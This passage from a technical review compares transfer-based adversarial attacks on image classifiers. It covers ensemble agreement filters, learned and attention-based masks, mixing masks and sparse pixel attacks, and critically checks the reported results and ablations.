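|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, −1, 2) | (2, 1, 2) | 0.80 | (+, 0, +) | (+, 0, +) | (+, 0, +) |
| 2 | (2, 1, 0) | (−1, 1, 1) | −0.26 | (+, +, +) | (+, +, +) | (0, +, 0) |
| 3 | (2, 1, −1) | (−1, −2, 1) | −0.83 | (+, −, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

At position 1, the products of the matching channels add up to 6 − 1 + 4 = 9. Dividing by the lengths of the vectors, √14 and 3, gives a cosine of 0.80. AdaEA keeps position 2 even though its cosine is negative, so the filter removes positions where the models strongly disagree but doesn't require them to agree.

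At position 3, the filter gives up a small gain on both surrogates, since the plain step there would have raised A's loss by 2 − 1 = 1 and B's by −1 + 2 = 1, in units of the step size. In the linear approximation, a sign step along the ensemble's gradient never lowers the ensemble's loss at any pixel, so dropping pixels can't make a single step raise that loss more. If the filter helps, it must do so by removing changes that would have lowered the loss of unseen models, or by changing the gradients at later steps.

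The effect of a fixed threshold also depends on the number of surrogates. The average pairwise cosine of $K$ vectors can't be lower than $-1/(K-1)$, because the squared length of the sum of $K$ unit vectors can't be negative. This minimum is −1 for two surrogates but −1/3 for four, which is barely below the threshold. If the colour gradients pointed in independent random directions, the filter would drop 35% of pixels with two surrogates and only about 3.5% with four. Chen and colleagues tuned the threshold with two surrogates and then used it with four. Their definition of the filter is also ambiguous, because the text describes an average over all models but the formula uses one model's average cosine to the others. With four surrogates and random gradients, the formula as written would drop about 19% of pixels.

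### What the filter adds

The ablation tests the parts of AdaEA separately, using two CNNs (ResNet-18 and Inception-v3) and two small transformers (ViT-Tiny and DeiT-Tiny) as surrogates. Judging by the scores, the dataset is almost certainly CIFAR-10. The table gives average success rates on unseen models, in percent.

| Method | CNN targets | Transformer targets | All targets |
|---|---|---|---|
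| Plain averaging | 29.96 | 23.94 | 27.29 |
| Model weights alone | 39.48 | 40.18 | 39.79 |
| Filter alone | 38.31 | 47.57 | 42.42 |
| Both | 40.85 | 49.69 | 44.78 |

The paper reports a gain of 22.4 points for the full method, but the difference between 44.78 and 27.29 is 17.49. The filter alone adds 15.13 points and the weights alone add 12.50, so their effects seem to overlap heavily.

Gradient domination could explain the overlap. If the CNNs' gradients are usually larger, plain averaging follows them at pixels where the two families conflict, which lowers the loss of many transformers. Dropping those pixels or giving the transformers more weight prevents this. This explanation fits the filter's gains, which were 23.6 points on transformer targets and 8.4 on CNNs. If no surrogate dominated, an unseen model's gradient would be about equally likely to agree with either family's at those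 pixels, so dropping them should make little difference.

The ablation can't confirm this explanation, because it doesn't include a sign vote or a filter that drops the same number of pixels at random. It would also help to know how many pixels the agreement filter removed, since a gain of 15 points would be surprising if it removed only a few percent.

Chen and colleagues chose the threshold of −0.3 because average success on the unseen models peaked there. Using the target models' results to choose the threshold probably makes the reported success rates slightly optimistic. Raising the threshold improved transfer to transformers but slightly reduced transfer to CNNs.

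On ImageNet, the full AdaEA method raised average attack success across eight target models from 46.38% to 49.36%. This gain of 2.98 points was much smaller than the 18.53 points it gained on CIFAR-10. Success rose by an average of 5.0 points against the four transformers and 1.0 point against the four CNNs.

### How AdaEA fares in other groups' tests

Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention*, reran AdaEA on ImageNet with the same four surrogates and the same 8/255 limit, but with nine transformers and eight CNNs as targets. They added AdaEA to three attacks. Each cell gives the average success rate in percent, first for plain averaging and then for AdaEA.

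| Attack | Transformer targets | CNN targets |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 20.3 → 30.8 | 27.6 → 41.6 |
| With momentum | 39.3 → 44.3 | 46.3 → 50.9 |
| With momentum and random resizing | 50.0 → 54.8 | 63.5 → 63.9 |

The paper prints 47.6 where the table has 50.9, but the eight scores behind that average give the higher number.

With plain I-FGSM as the base attack, AdaEA helped far more here than in the original ImageNet test. Its advantage shrank as the base attack improved, and almost vanished on CNNs. Momentum may be part of the reason, since it already steadies the attack's direction and can keep changing pixels whose gradients the filter has set to zero.

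With momentum and random resizing, AdaEA did worse than plain averaging against defences. On six further models, four of them adversarially trained, its average success rate was 56.6%, compared with 59.1% for plain averaging. Across nine defence methods, most of which clean or alter the image, it was 40.6%, compared with 42.4%.

The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues is even less favourable to AdaEA. Its four surrogates were CNNs, and most of its ensemble attacks used momentum. AdaEA had a mean success rate of 67.1%, compared with 66.8% for plain averaging, but these figures include success on the surrogates themselves. On the four unseen transformers, the means were 54.1% for AdaEA and 54.4% for plain averaging.

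Wang and colleagues conclude that adaptive methods outperform equal weights, but only one of the four methods they cite, AdaEA, has a higher overall average than plain averaging in their table. Xiong and colleagues' attack, SVRE, scored 66.2%, SMER scored 65.3%, and CWA scored 59.7%. The best ensemble attack, MBA, scored 74.1% overall and 71.0% on the unseen transformers. It fine-tunes a surrogate to produce a distribution of models, then attacks several samples from it. Greater variety among the surrogates seems to have helped more than a better rule for combining them.

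The choice of surrogates probably explains part of AdaEA's poor results. None of them was a transformer, so neither the weights nor the filter could correct an average that favoured CNNs. Chen and colleagues also found only a small gain on transformers when all their surrogates were CNNs. The benchmark also includes targeted attacks, which try to make the model output a particular wrong class. AdaEA's average success rate on these was 8.0%, compared with 26.2% for plain averaging, and both stayed below 1% on every transformer.

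### When surrogates agree for the wrong reasons

Agreement between surrogates is useful only if it helps predict how the target will behave. Four CNNs might agree about a pixel because of a property that CNNs share and transformers lack. Xiong and colleagues describe a similar problem with plain averaging, which they say can overfit the ensemble much as an ordinary attack overfits a single surrogate. Filtering by agreement may make this worse by removing the pixels on which the surrogates differ, so that the attack depends more on what they share.

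Zou and colleagues raise the related objection that AdaEA's filter gives up model diversity for a steadier direction. They replaced the areas most important to a ResNet-18 with random noise in 1,000 ImageNet images to show how much the model families differ. As they enlarged these areas, accuracy fell by up to 30% on CNNs but by less than 10% on transformers. A pixel on which the two families conflict may therefore still be a good choice against one of them. Dropping it is a sensible compromise when the attacker doesn't know which family the target belongs to.

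One response is to choose surrogates that have little in common, which makes any agreement between them more informative. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) computes the average gradient cosine for every pair of candidate models. It starts with the least similar pair, then adds models one at a time by comparing the remaining candidates with those already chosen. This should reduce, but not eliminate, the risk that the surrogates share quirks. Gradient cosines between ordinary ImageNet models are often close to zero, so the ranking may depend on small differences. The most unusual candidate may also be unlike the target model.

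Zou and colleagues instead try to use the disagreement between surrogates. Their attack adds gradients computed while the areas each surrogate relies on most are hidden. With I-FGSM, it reached 46.7% on transformers and 51.0% on CNNs, compared with 30.8% and 41.6% for AdaEA. The comparison isn't quite even, because their attack computes at least 32 gradients per step, while AdaEA computes about one per surrogate and makes some trial predictions.

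A more modest defence of agreement is that it has worked on unseen models when the surrogates were varied enough. AdaEA's gains in the tests by Chen and by Zou support this. But the targets in those tests were mostly CNNs and transformers, and the surrogates included both, so the results are weaker evidence for transfer to a target from a family that the surrogates don't represent.

### Shared directions instead of shared pixels

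Two other attacks try to find what the surrogates have in common without dropping any pixels. SVRE starts each step by computing the average gradient $g^{ens}$ at the current image $x_t$. It then makes a series of trial updates, each with one randomly chosen surrogate $k$. At the trial image $\tilde{x}$, it uses the corrected gradient

$$\tilde{g} = \nabla J_k(\tilde{x}) - \big(\nabla J_k(x_t) - g^{ens}\big).$$

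The part in brackets is the difference between that surrogate's gradient and the average gradient at the start of the step. Subtracting it removes the surrogate's initial bias. On the first trial update, $\tilde{x}$ equals $x_t$, so the result is the average gradient. Later updates add to this average the change in the chosen surrogate's gradient since the start of the step. With four surrogates there are 16 trial updates, and the real image then moves according to the gradient accumulated over them.

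The idea behind SVRE is reasonable, but its results are inconsistent. In Chen and colleagues' ImageNet test, SVRE beat plain averaging by 0.01 points. In Zou and colleagues' test with momentum, it gained 5.2 points on CNNs but lost 2.2 on transformers. Steadying the average may preserve its bias towards the models that dominate it.

*Harmonizing Intra-coherence and Inter-divergence in Ensemble Attacks for Adversarial Transferability* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces HEAT, an attack that looks for directions the surrogates' gradients share across the whole image. HEAT stacks the gradients as the rows of a matrix and applies singular value decomposition. This produces perpendicular directions, each with a singular value that measures how much of the combined gradients lies along it. HEAT keeps the leading directions until their singular values reach 70% of the total, sums them weighted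 by those values, and takes a step along the sign of the sum.

Suppose an image has two values and the models' gradients are (3, 1) and (3, −1). The models agree only on the first value. The leading direction contains only that value, and its singular value is 75% of the sum of the singular values, so in this case HEAT ignores the second value, as an agreement filter would.

By contrast, if the gradients are perpendicular and unequal in length, such as (10, 0) and (0, 1), the leading direction is just the first model's gradient. It accounts for 91% of the total, and HEAT discards the other model, which is gradient domination again. The sign of a singular direction is also arbitrary, since the decomposition is equally valid with the direction reversed, but the published algorithm doesn't check which way raises the loss. HEAT's later stages may reduce both problems, because they compute fresh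 gradients at the new image and weight each surrogate separately.

On CIFAR-10, the shared direction alone raised average success on unseen models from 12.96% to 31.72%, and the full method, HEAT, reached 40.31%. Ma and colleagues report 32.28% for AdaEA in the same test. On ImageNet, HEAT reached 44.11% and AdaEA 38.32%, while on CIFAR-100 the gap between them was less than one percentage point.

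The ImageNet comparison depends heavily on the set-up. Plain averaging scored 18.37% in Ma and colleagues' test but 46.38% in Chen and colleagues' test, although both used the same surrogates, targets and limit on each pixel. HEAT's score is lower than Chen and colleagues' score for plain averaging. Ma and colleagues took ten steps of 0.8/255, and Chen and colleagues took 20 steps of 2/255, which may account for some of the difference. HEAT may well be better than AdaEA under one set of conditions, but the size of its advantage is hard to generalise.

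### Dropping pixels to hide the perturbation

A pixel mask can also make a perturbation harder to notice. *SEGA* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) attacks models that score a photograph's quality without seeing a clean original. It averages each surrogate's gradient over ten noisy copies of the image, averages the results across three surrogates, and takes one step using the sign of that average. It then cancels the change wherever the averaged gradient is small or a person would probably notice the change.

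The rule that drops pixels with a small average gradient removes some of the same pixels as an agreement filter, because gradients of +5 and −5 average to zero. But it also removes pixels where every surrogate has a small gradient in the same direction, and it keeps pixels where one surrogate's large gradient outweighs opposite gradients from the rest.

Liu and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the target model's quality scores after the attack and the original ranking of the images, so a lower correlation means a stronger attack. In one set of tests, averaging across surrogates reduced the correlation from 0.836 to 0.786. Averaging over noisy copies reduced it to 0.670, and doing both reduced it to 0.571. In a separate test, adding both masks raised the correlation from 0.522 to 0.562, so the attack transferred slightly less well. But the altered images looked more like the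 originals, with a standard similarity score rising from 0.749 to 0.857.

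## Masking regions that only one model relies on

In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Learnable Patch-wise Masks*, Wei and Zhao (2023) mask regions of the input image that a single model relies on and others ignore, whereas an agreement filter works on the gradient.

Wei and Zhao began with saliency maps, which show how strongly a model's output responds to each part of an image. The maps for ResNet-50, Inception-v3 and VGG-16 overlapped on the main object, but each also had bright areas of its own, some of them in the background. Wei and Zhao attribute this pattern to training. Every model learns to use the object because the label names it, but each may come to rely on different parts of the background, which the label doesn't describe. If this explanation is right, an attack overfits its surrogate partly because it follows the gradient into background regions that other models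 don't use.

### How the search scores a mask

The mask $M$ divides the image into square patches and gives each one a 1 (keep) or a 0 (hide). At each step, the attack multiplies the image by the mask before computing the gradient:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_t} J(x_t \odot M, y)).$$

Masking these regions, like other input masking, can help adversarial examples transfer by keeping the hidden pixels unchanged or by reversing the direction in which visible pixels change. Wei and Zhao's experiments don't separate the two effects.

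No formula identifies the model-specific regions, so Wei and Zhao search for a mask that works. They attack the surrogate through a candidate mask, then test the result on three stand-in models: ResNet-50, VGG-16 and DenseNet-161. If $L_k$ is the loss on stand-in $k$ and $\bar{L}$ is the average of the three, the mask's score is

$$\phi = -\sum_k L_k + \sum_k (L_k - \bar{L})^2.$$

Lower scores are better. High losses lower the score through the first sum, and uneven losses raise it through the second. Suppose one mask produces losses of 6, 1 and 1 on the three stand-ins. The total is 8 and the squared deviations add up to 16.67, so the score is 8.67. A second mask produces a loss of 2.5 on every stand-in, which gives a better score of −7.5 despite the smaller total. This seems the right choice, since the second image probably fools all three models and the first may fool only one. A loss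 of 2.5 means the model gives the correct class a probability of only 8%, while a loss of 1 means 37%.

But the penalty grows with the square of the deviations, so a mask can get a worse score even when it is better on every model. A mask with losses of 6, 3 and 3 scores −6 and ranks below a mask with a loss of 2.5 on all three models. Raising one stand-in's loss makes the score worse once that loss is more than 0.5 above the average. Ranking masks by their lowest loss would avoid this.

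The search uses differential evolution, which repeatedly combines good candidates and tests the results. It starts with 40 random masks, each hiding about a tenth of the patches. In every generation, it creates 12 masks from pairs of the best ones, copying the patches on which the parents agree and choosing the rest at random. It also draws 28 new random masks, then keeps the best 40 of the old and new masks. Ten generations require about 440 trial attacks of ten steps each, and Wei and Zhao report a search time of 14.9 seconds per image.

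The final attack uses 12 learned masks for each image, and success rose with the number of masks. The paper describes each step as using their "intersection", which is hard to take literally. Independent random masks would hide about 72% of the image if the attack kept only the patches that all 12 keep, and almost nothing if it hid only the patches that all 12 hide. Perhaps the attack uses the masks in turn or averages their gradients. The difference matters because averaging gradients over altered copies of an image often improves transfer whatever the alteration is.

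### What the learned masks gained

Wei and Zhao tested the masks on 1,000 ImageNet images, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and a perturbation limit of 16/255. They counted an attack as successful whenever the target misclassified the image. The masks raised the average success rate from 36.57% to 42.74% with momentum and from 25.21% to 27.66% without it. Those averages include the surrogate, on which all four attacks had a 100% success rate. On the 11 other models and defences, the average rose from 30.8% to 37.5% with momentum and from 18.4% to 21.1% without it.

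The improvement was mostly on undefended models. With momentum, average success rose by 12.4 points on four ordinary CNNs but only 3.5 points on seven defences, which included robust models and methods that alter the image before classification. Without momentum, the gain on the defences was 0.7 points.

The masks also helped less when the base attack was stronger. In one test, Wei and Zhao attacked three CNN surrogates together and measured transfer to eight transformers. Learned masks raised success from 76.51% to 83.80% for a momentum attack that also resized, shifted and rescaled the image. When the attack also varied the image's frequency content, the masks raised success only from 85.91% to 86.46%. Neither the surrogates nor the stand-ins included a transformer, so the larger gain is good evidence that the masks also help against models unlike the stand-ins.

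The learned masks did less well in the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, which used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and momentum as the base attack. Mean success, including success on the surrogate, was 39.7% with learned masks and 38.3% with momentum alone. MaskBlock, which involves no learning and adds up the gradients obtained by hiding each block of the image in turn, reached 41.8%. The test may have been unfavourable to the learned masks. If the benchmark kept the original stand-ins, one of them was the surrogate itself, which would have provided little information about transfer. Wang, Zheng and colleagues also warn that tests with a single ordinary ResNet-50 surrogate can overestimate transfer, though that affects all the attacks in the comparison.

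### Random masks and the extra models

Wei and Zhao ran the attack with random masks to test whether learning the mask matters. The table gives success rates in percent for the attack without momentum.

| Target | No mask | Random masks | Learned masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 16.7 | 19.3 | 21.2 |
| Inception-v4 | 26.7 | 30.8 | 33.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 24.1 | 27.4 | 30.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 21.5 | 23.8 | 28.8 |
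| Average | 22.3 | 25.3 | 28.4 |

Random masks supply about half of the gain. They don't specifically target model-specific regions, so their half most likely comes from the variety they add to the gradients. With momentum, the pattern was similar on a robust Inception-v3, where the success rate was 31.4% without masks, 34.4% with random masks and 36.6% with learned ones.

Random masking may contribute slightly less than this, because the published algorithm scores the 40 starting masks before the first generation. If the control used the best of these, its masks weren't entirely random. The search stops helping quite early. Five generations, with eight attack steps per trial, averaged 28.25% on the same four targets in less than half the time.

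The other half of the gain depends on information that the baseline attack lacks, because the search uses three extra models. One of them, ResNet-50, belongs to the same family as two of the targets, but the evidence that this helped is weak. Learned masks beat random ones by an average of 3.9 points on the two ResNets and 2.2 points on the two Inception models, but in the shorter search the gaps were 2.8 and 3.1 points, respectively.

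A bigger problem is that anyone who has the three stand-ins could attack them directly. Wei and Zhao don't report the natural baseline, an attack that averages the gradients of all four models. Even when they attack several surrogates, the masked attack still has the stand-ins as additional models. Their results therefore show that a mask can add useful information from other models to an attack on one surrogate, but not that this is the best use of those models.

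### Single pixels and patches

Patch size made a large difference. Masking individual pixels reduced transfer, and success rose as the patches grew, up to a point. Wei and Zhao settled on patches 32 pixels wide. They suggest that masking scattered pixels leaves model-specific regions in place and produces poor gradients, which is plausible, since a network can often fill in a missing pixel from its neighbours. The pixel-level search may also have failed because 440 trials are far too few to find a good combination among the 89,401 pixels of a 299 by 299 image.

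Other attacks drop individual pixels, with better results. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework* (2021) randomly drops input pixels during the attack and reports better transfer. In its tests, dropping up to half of the pixels barely changed the model's loss or accuracy on the original images. *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2021) averages gradients over many copies of the image with different pixels missing. It uses the average to weight features inside the network, on the theory that object features will survive the dropping and model-specific ones will cancel out.

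These attacks drop pixels to vary the gradients, and they don't depend on finding the right pixels to drop. Still, dropping patches seems to work better than dropping individual pixels. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, a later version of the feature attack that masks patches of several sizes did substantially better than the original. Gu and colleagues describe a related attack on transformers, PatchOut, which perturbs a different subset of patches at each step instead of masking them.

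### Is the background really model-specific?

Wei and Zhao's main evidence is that the hidden patches gathered in the background as the search progressed, while the object stayed visible. They also used a clustering coefficient to measure how compact the saliency maps were. Applying the mask raised it from 0.179 to 0.212 on Inception-v3, and by similar amounts on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. But the coefficient is calculated for each model separately, and two models could have compact maps in different places. A random mask over the background might also remove scattered bright spots, but Wei and Zhao don't report a result for one.

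The search could also avoid masking the object because its pixels are among the most useful to the attack. *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space* (2021) found that foreground regions were far more vulnerable to perturbation than the background. If so, hiding part of the object would weaken the attack, while hiding the background would have little effect. The search would then favor masks that cover the background even if background gradients transferred reasonably well, and the benefit would come from varying the image. Comparing learned masks with random ones that hide the same amount of background would help distinguish these explanations.

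Some results support the original explanation. *Transferable Physical Attack against Object Detection with Separable Attention* (2022) averaged a model's attention maps over flipped, resized and shifted copies of each image. This mostly removed bright spots in the background and changed the foreground little, and attack success rose by about 20%. The averaging may also have made the attack more stable in other ways. *Defense That Attacks* argues that robust models focus on the same meaningful regions, such as an ostrich's head, body and legs, so perturbations aimed there transfer better.

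However, *Attack Anything* (2024) perturbed only the background and still fooled object detectors that it had not used to compute the perturbation. Some of these perturbations transferred only between detectors with similar structures, so the way detectors use backgrounds may be partly model-specific. These results may not extend to classifiers, which may use context differently.

Zou and colleagues provide stronger counter-evidence from classifiers. Their attack uses the ordinary gradient and a second one computed with the surrogate's focus regions hidden, which is almost the reverse of hiding the background. Average success fell by 9.2 points without the second gradient and by 7.4 without the ordinary one. Computing the second gradient from the remaining regions also worked better than computing it from the focus regions or random patches. Zou and colleagues attribute this to differences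 between model families, since a transformer may use the areas that a CNN neglects.

The two attacks don't flatly contradict each other, because Zou and colleagues also keep a gradient computed with the whole image visible. The models also differ, and Wei and Zhao's explanation, which they developed from three CNNs, may hold better for CNNs. But if hiding the background and hiding the object can both improve transfer, better transfer doesn't prove that a mask has removed model-specific regions. What fills the hidden areas may also matter. Zou and colleagues gained about 2.7 points by using random noise instead of solid black or white, whereas Wei and Zhao set the hidden areas to zero.

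### Using one model's attention

A search over stand-ins is expensive, so several attacks use a map from the surrogate alone. The usual tool is Grad-CAM, which works on the feature maps in a late layer of the network. Let $A_c$ be one of these maps and $f_y$ the model's score for class $y$. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the score over each map to get a weight, then adds up the weighted maps:

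$$\alpha_c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f_y}{\partial A_c[i,j]}, \qquad H = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_c \alpha_c A_c\Big).$$

Here $Z$ is a scaling constant, and $H$ is a heat map of the areas that support the class. The attack enlarges $H$ to the size of the image. The last feature maps of a ResNet are seven by seven for a 224-pixel image, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. At this coarse resolution, the map shows which region matters but can't rank the pixels inside it.

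In a plain sign step, multiplying the gradient by this map would have an effect only where the map is zero. Attention-guided attacks therefore tend to put the map in the objective. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Samples via Attention* (Wu, Su and colleagues, 2020) rewards a perturbation for making the heat map differ from that of the clean image. *Universal Adversarial Attack on Attention and the Resulting Dataset DAmageNet* (2020) suppresses the heat map for the correct class or shifts attention elsewhere. Both methods can still perturb the whole image.

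These attacks should transfer if different models attend to the same places. *Universal Adversarial Attack on Attention* shows similar heat maps for VGG-19, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121. But *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability via Component-Wise Transformation* (2025) found that attention varied considerably between models even when they predicted the same class, and *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Block Shuffle and Rotation* (2023) found that heat maps of adversarial examples differed between the surrogate and the target. The choice of models probably explains part of the disagreement. The difference between clean and perturbed images may also contribute, since a perturbation can shift one model's attention without shifting another's.

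Attention also seems to be an unreliable guide to which attacks transfer. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability via Component-Wise Transformation* reports that shuffling and rotating blocks often moves attention outside the object. Yet in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the shuffle-and-rotate attack averaged 74.0%, far above both masking attacks.

### Salient regions in targeted attacks

Xu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting the Targeted Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Salient Region*, use the heat map to create extra images on which the perturbation has to work, rather than to limit where it can fall. Their targeted attack cuts out the part of the clean image where the heat map exceeds a threshold, enlarges random crops of it, and adds the same perturbation to these crops and to the full image. It then adjusts the perturbation to push both towards the chosen wrong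 class.

An ablation used each of four CNNs in turn as the surrogate. The average success rate was 23.8% for the base attack, 27.3% with the salient region added, 30.5% with strong features inside the surrogate randomly dropped instead, and 32.8% with both. Self-Universality, an earlier attack that crops from anywhere in the image, scored 26.4%. It also rewards similar features in the crop and the full image, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that choosing the salient region adds little over cropping from anywhere.

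One experiment appears to show a much larger effect, but it tested only one photograph. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the target, attacks succeeded 84.4% of the time with crops from the salient region, 62.9% with crops from the whole image and 42.3% with crops from outside the salient region. Each condition ran 1,600 attacks on copies of that photograph, which reduces the noise from random cropping but doesn't test whether the result holds for other images.

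Differences in attention are a particular problem for targeted attacks, which have to make a model recognise something that isn't in the picture. Different models may attend to different regions when classifying the same image. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) gives an example in which the chosen class was marmoset. The surrogate attended to the lower part of a flower crown, but three target models attended to very different regions, and the attack failed on them. The proposed remedy is to add evidence for the chosen class to many parts of the image, so that some of it falls in the regions each model attends to.

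### Masks that mix in another image

Some masks vary the image without hiding any of it. Wang, Ying and colleagues (2023), in *Boost Adversarial Transferability by Uniform Scale and Mix Mask Method*, build a mask from a randomly chosen image $x'$ of another class:

$$M = (1-r) + 2r\,x', \qquad x^{m} = M \odot x.$$

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so with $r = 0.5$ the mask multiplies each value by something between 0.5 and 1.5. A pixel with a value of 0.4 becomes 0.56 if the other image has 0.9 there, and 0.24 if it has 0.1. An earlier attack, Admix, adds a fraction of the other image instead, so it can only make pixels brighter. It can also swamp dark areas, whereas a mixing mask changes each pixel in proportion to its original value.

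The full method, US-MM, combines three such masks with five brightness levels, so each step requires 15 gradients. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, its success rate averaged 91.8% on five other CNNs, compared with 80.0% for Admix. Part of that gain comes from a better choice of brightness levels, but the mask also beat Admix when both used the same levels and number of gradients, so multiplying seems to work better than adding. Success rose until $r$ reached about 0.5 and then fell slightly, presumably because stronger masks damage the original image.

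In the 2026 benchmark, US-MM averaged 63.9% and Admix 56.6%, both well above the learned patch mask. Neither method selects model-specific regions, since both choose the other image at random. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability via Component-Wise Transformation* also found that US-MM barely changed where models focus. The comparison with learned masks is uneven because US-MM averages many gradients at every step, but it suggests that careful selection of regions matters less than varying the image and averaging the results.

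## Changing only a small share of the pixels

The masking attacks hide parts of the image from the surrogate but can still perturb every pixel. An attack that may change only a small share of the pixels has to choose which ones. White-box attacks need very few pixels to fool a model. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, attacks could give any colour to 50 of the 50,176 pixels in an ImageNet photograph, and the strongest cut an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy to 3.3%. There is much less evidence on transfer because, as Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, researchers have mostly tested sparse attacks on the surrogate itself.

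### Picking pixels from one image's gradient

Finding the smallest set of pixels that fools a model is NP-hard, so practical attacks approximate it. SparseFool treats the decision boundary as flat near the image and minimises the total change instead of the number of changed pixels. If the boundary is flat, the smallest total change that crosses it comes from pushing the most influential colour value as far as it can go, then the next, so few values change. SparseFool then re-estimates the boundary and repeats the step. GreedyFool uses the gradient to add the most influential pixels, then removes any that are redundant.

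*Sparse-PGD* (2024) limits the number of perturbed pixels to $k$. It writes the perturbation as $\delta = p \odot m$, where $p$ holds the colour changes and $m$ is a mask with at most $k$ ones. Gradient steps can't directly adjust a mask of zeros and ones, so the attack updates a continuous score for each pixel and selects the $k$ pixels with the highest scores. One version updates the colour changes only at the selected pixels, while another updates them at every pixel.

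Some of these attacks transfer badly because they stop too soon. By default, GreedyFool stops once it has fooled the surrogate. Ming, Ren and colleagues tested it in *Transferable Structural Sparse Adversarial Attack Via Exact Group Sparsity Training*, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a cap of 10/255 on the change to each colour value. It changed 0.59% of the pixels, and the resulting images fooled three other CNNs an average of 2.5% of the time. When the attack had to continue until the wrong class was well ahead, it changed 12.64% of the pixels and the average rose to 16.8%.

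### How well gradients rank pixels

All these attacks use the gradient to predict which pixels matter, but the prediction is exact only for tiny changes, and sparse attacks often make large ones. Let $g_i$ be the gradient, at pixel $i$, of the margin between the right class and the best wrong one. If changing the pixel's colour by $\delta_i$ changes the margin by $\Delta_i$, then

$$\left|\Delta_i - g_i \cdot \delta_i\right| \le \tfrac{1}{2} L_i \lVert \delta_i \rVert_2^2,$$

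where $L_i$ limits how quickly the gradient changes with the pixel's colour. When a pixel can take any colour, the squared length on the right can be as large as 3, so the error can exceed the predicted effect.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested how well the gradient predicts the effect of adding a pixel to the attack by pausing white-box searches partway through and trying each unused pixel. On four robust ImageNet models, the rank correlation between predicted and true effects was only 0.06 to 0.12. On an ordinary ResNet-50 it was −0.17, so the pixels the gradient ranked higher tended to be slightly less useful. The gradient was much better at predicting the effect of removing an already changed pixel, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.65 on the robust models and 0.43 on the ordinary one.

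The ranking was especially misleading at the top. On one robust ResNet-18, the 0.1% of unused pixels with the highest scores should have lowered the margin by 0.074 on average, but they raised it by 0.020. The pixels with the largest gradients also had the least linear effects.

The sign of the gradient was more useful than its size, but only modestly better than chance. Moving each of a pixel's three colour values to one end of its range gives eight possible changes. On the ImageNet models, the change indicated by the signs was the best of the eight for 15% to 23% of pixels, compared with 12.5% by chance.

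These figures probably understate how useful gradients are at the start of an attack. Within the first 100 steps, the search accepted gradient-guided swaps 1.2 to 4.3 times as often as random ones on the five ImageNet models. By step 1,000, it accepted them less often than random swaps on three of the five. The figures also come from attacks with no cap on the colour change. Under a cap of $\epsilon$, the predicted effect shrinks in proportion to $\epsilon$ and the error bound in proportion to $\epsilon^2$, so at 10/255 the error is about 25 times smaller relative to the effect. But an attack with that cap usually needs to change thousands of pixels, and interactions between them add further errors.

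A transfer attack also has to rely on a surrogate's gradient instead of the target's. *GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) provides a fairly clean test of how much this weakens an attack. Its attack visits pixels one at a time, tests on the target the eight ways of changing a pixel's three colour channels by ±4/255, and keeps the best if it helps. The surrogate determines only the order of the pixels, which matters because 20,000 queries are enough to reach at most 2,500 pixels, or 5% of an ImageNet photograph.

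| Source of the pixel order | Success on ResNet-50 (%) |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 itself | 86.1 |
| ConvNeXt | 60.0 |
| Swin | 59.2 |
| ResNet-18 | 57.6 |
| Random order | 54.9 |

The best surrogate ranking improved on random order by only about 16% as much as the target's own gradient did. The rankings may have been less relevant to the target because the surrogates were robust models and the target was not. But an ordinary surrogate wouldn't necessarily do better, since Wang, Zheng and colleagues found almost no similarity between the sensitivity maps of ordinary models.

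### Training a network to place the pixels

*Transferable Sparse Adversarial Attack* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2021) argues that per-image attacks overfit to the surrogate because they depend so heavily on its gradient at one image. The paper's attack, TSAA, trains a generator, a network that takes an image and outputs a perturbation. The generator has to learn changes that work across the whole ImageNet training set, so it should depend less on how the surrogate behaves at any single image. But it still learns from only one surrogate, so it can overfit to that model in other ways.

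For every pixel, the generator outputs a colour change $r$, within the cap $\epsilon$, and a score $q$ between 0 and 1. TSAA rounds the scores to get the mask $m$, and the perturbation is $r \odot m$. Rounding blocks the gradient, so during training TSAA rounds a random subset of the scores and passes gradients through the rest. It rounds all of them when it makes the final adversarial example.

The training loss is

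$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{adv} + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1 + \lambda_q \lVert q - m \rVert_2.$$

The first term is the surrogate's margin for the correct class, which training is meant to reduce. The second counts the pixels in the mask, and the third pushes the scores towards 0 or 1 so that rounding them changes little. He et al. apply the sparsity penalty to the mask because penalising the perturbation itself would mostly shrink the colour changes, leaving a faint perturbation spread over many pixels.

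The sparsity coefficient $\lambda$ is effectively the amount each changed pixel adds to the loss. If we take the formula at face value with $\lambda = 0.00015$, changing all 50,176 pixels would add 7.5 to the loss, and changing a tenth of them would add 0.75. Training should drop a pixel from the perturbation if changing it lowers the surrogate's margin by less than $\lambda$. Because this criterion depends only on the surrogate, training can drop a pixel that would have been useful against other models.

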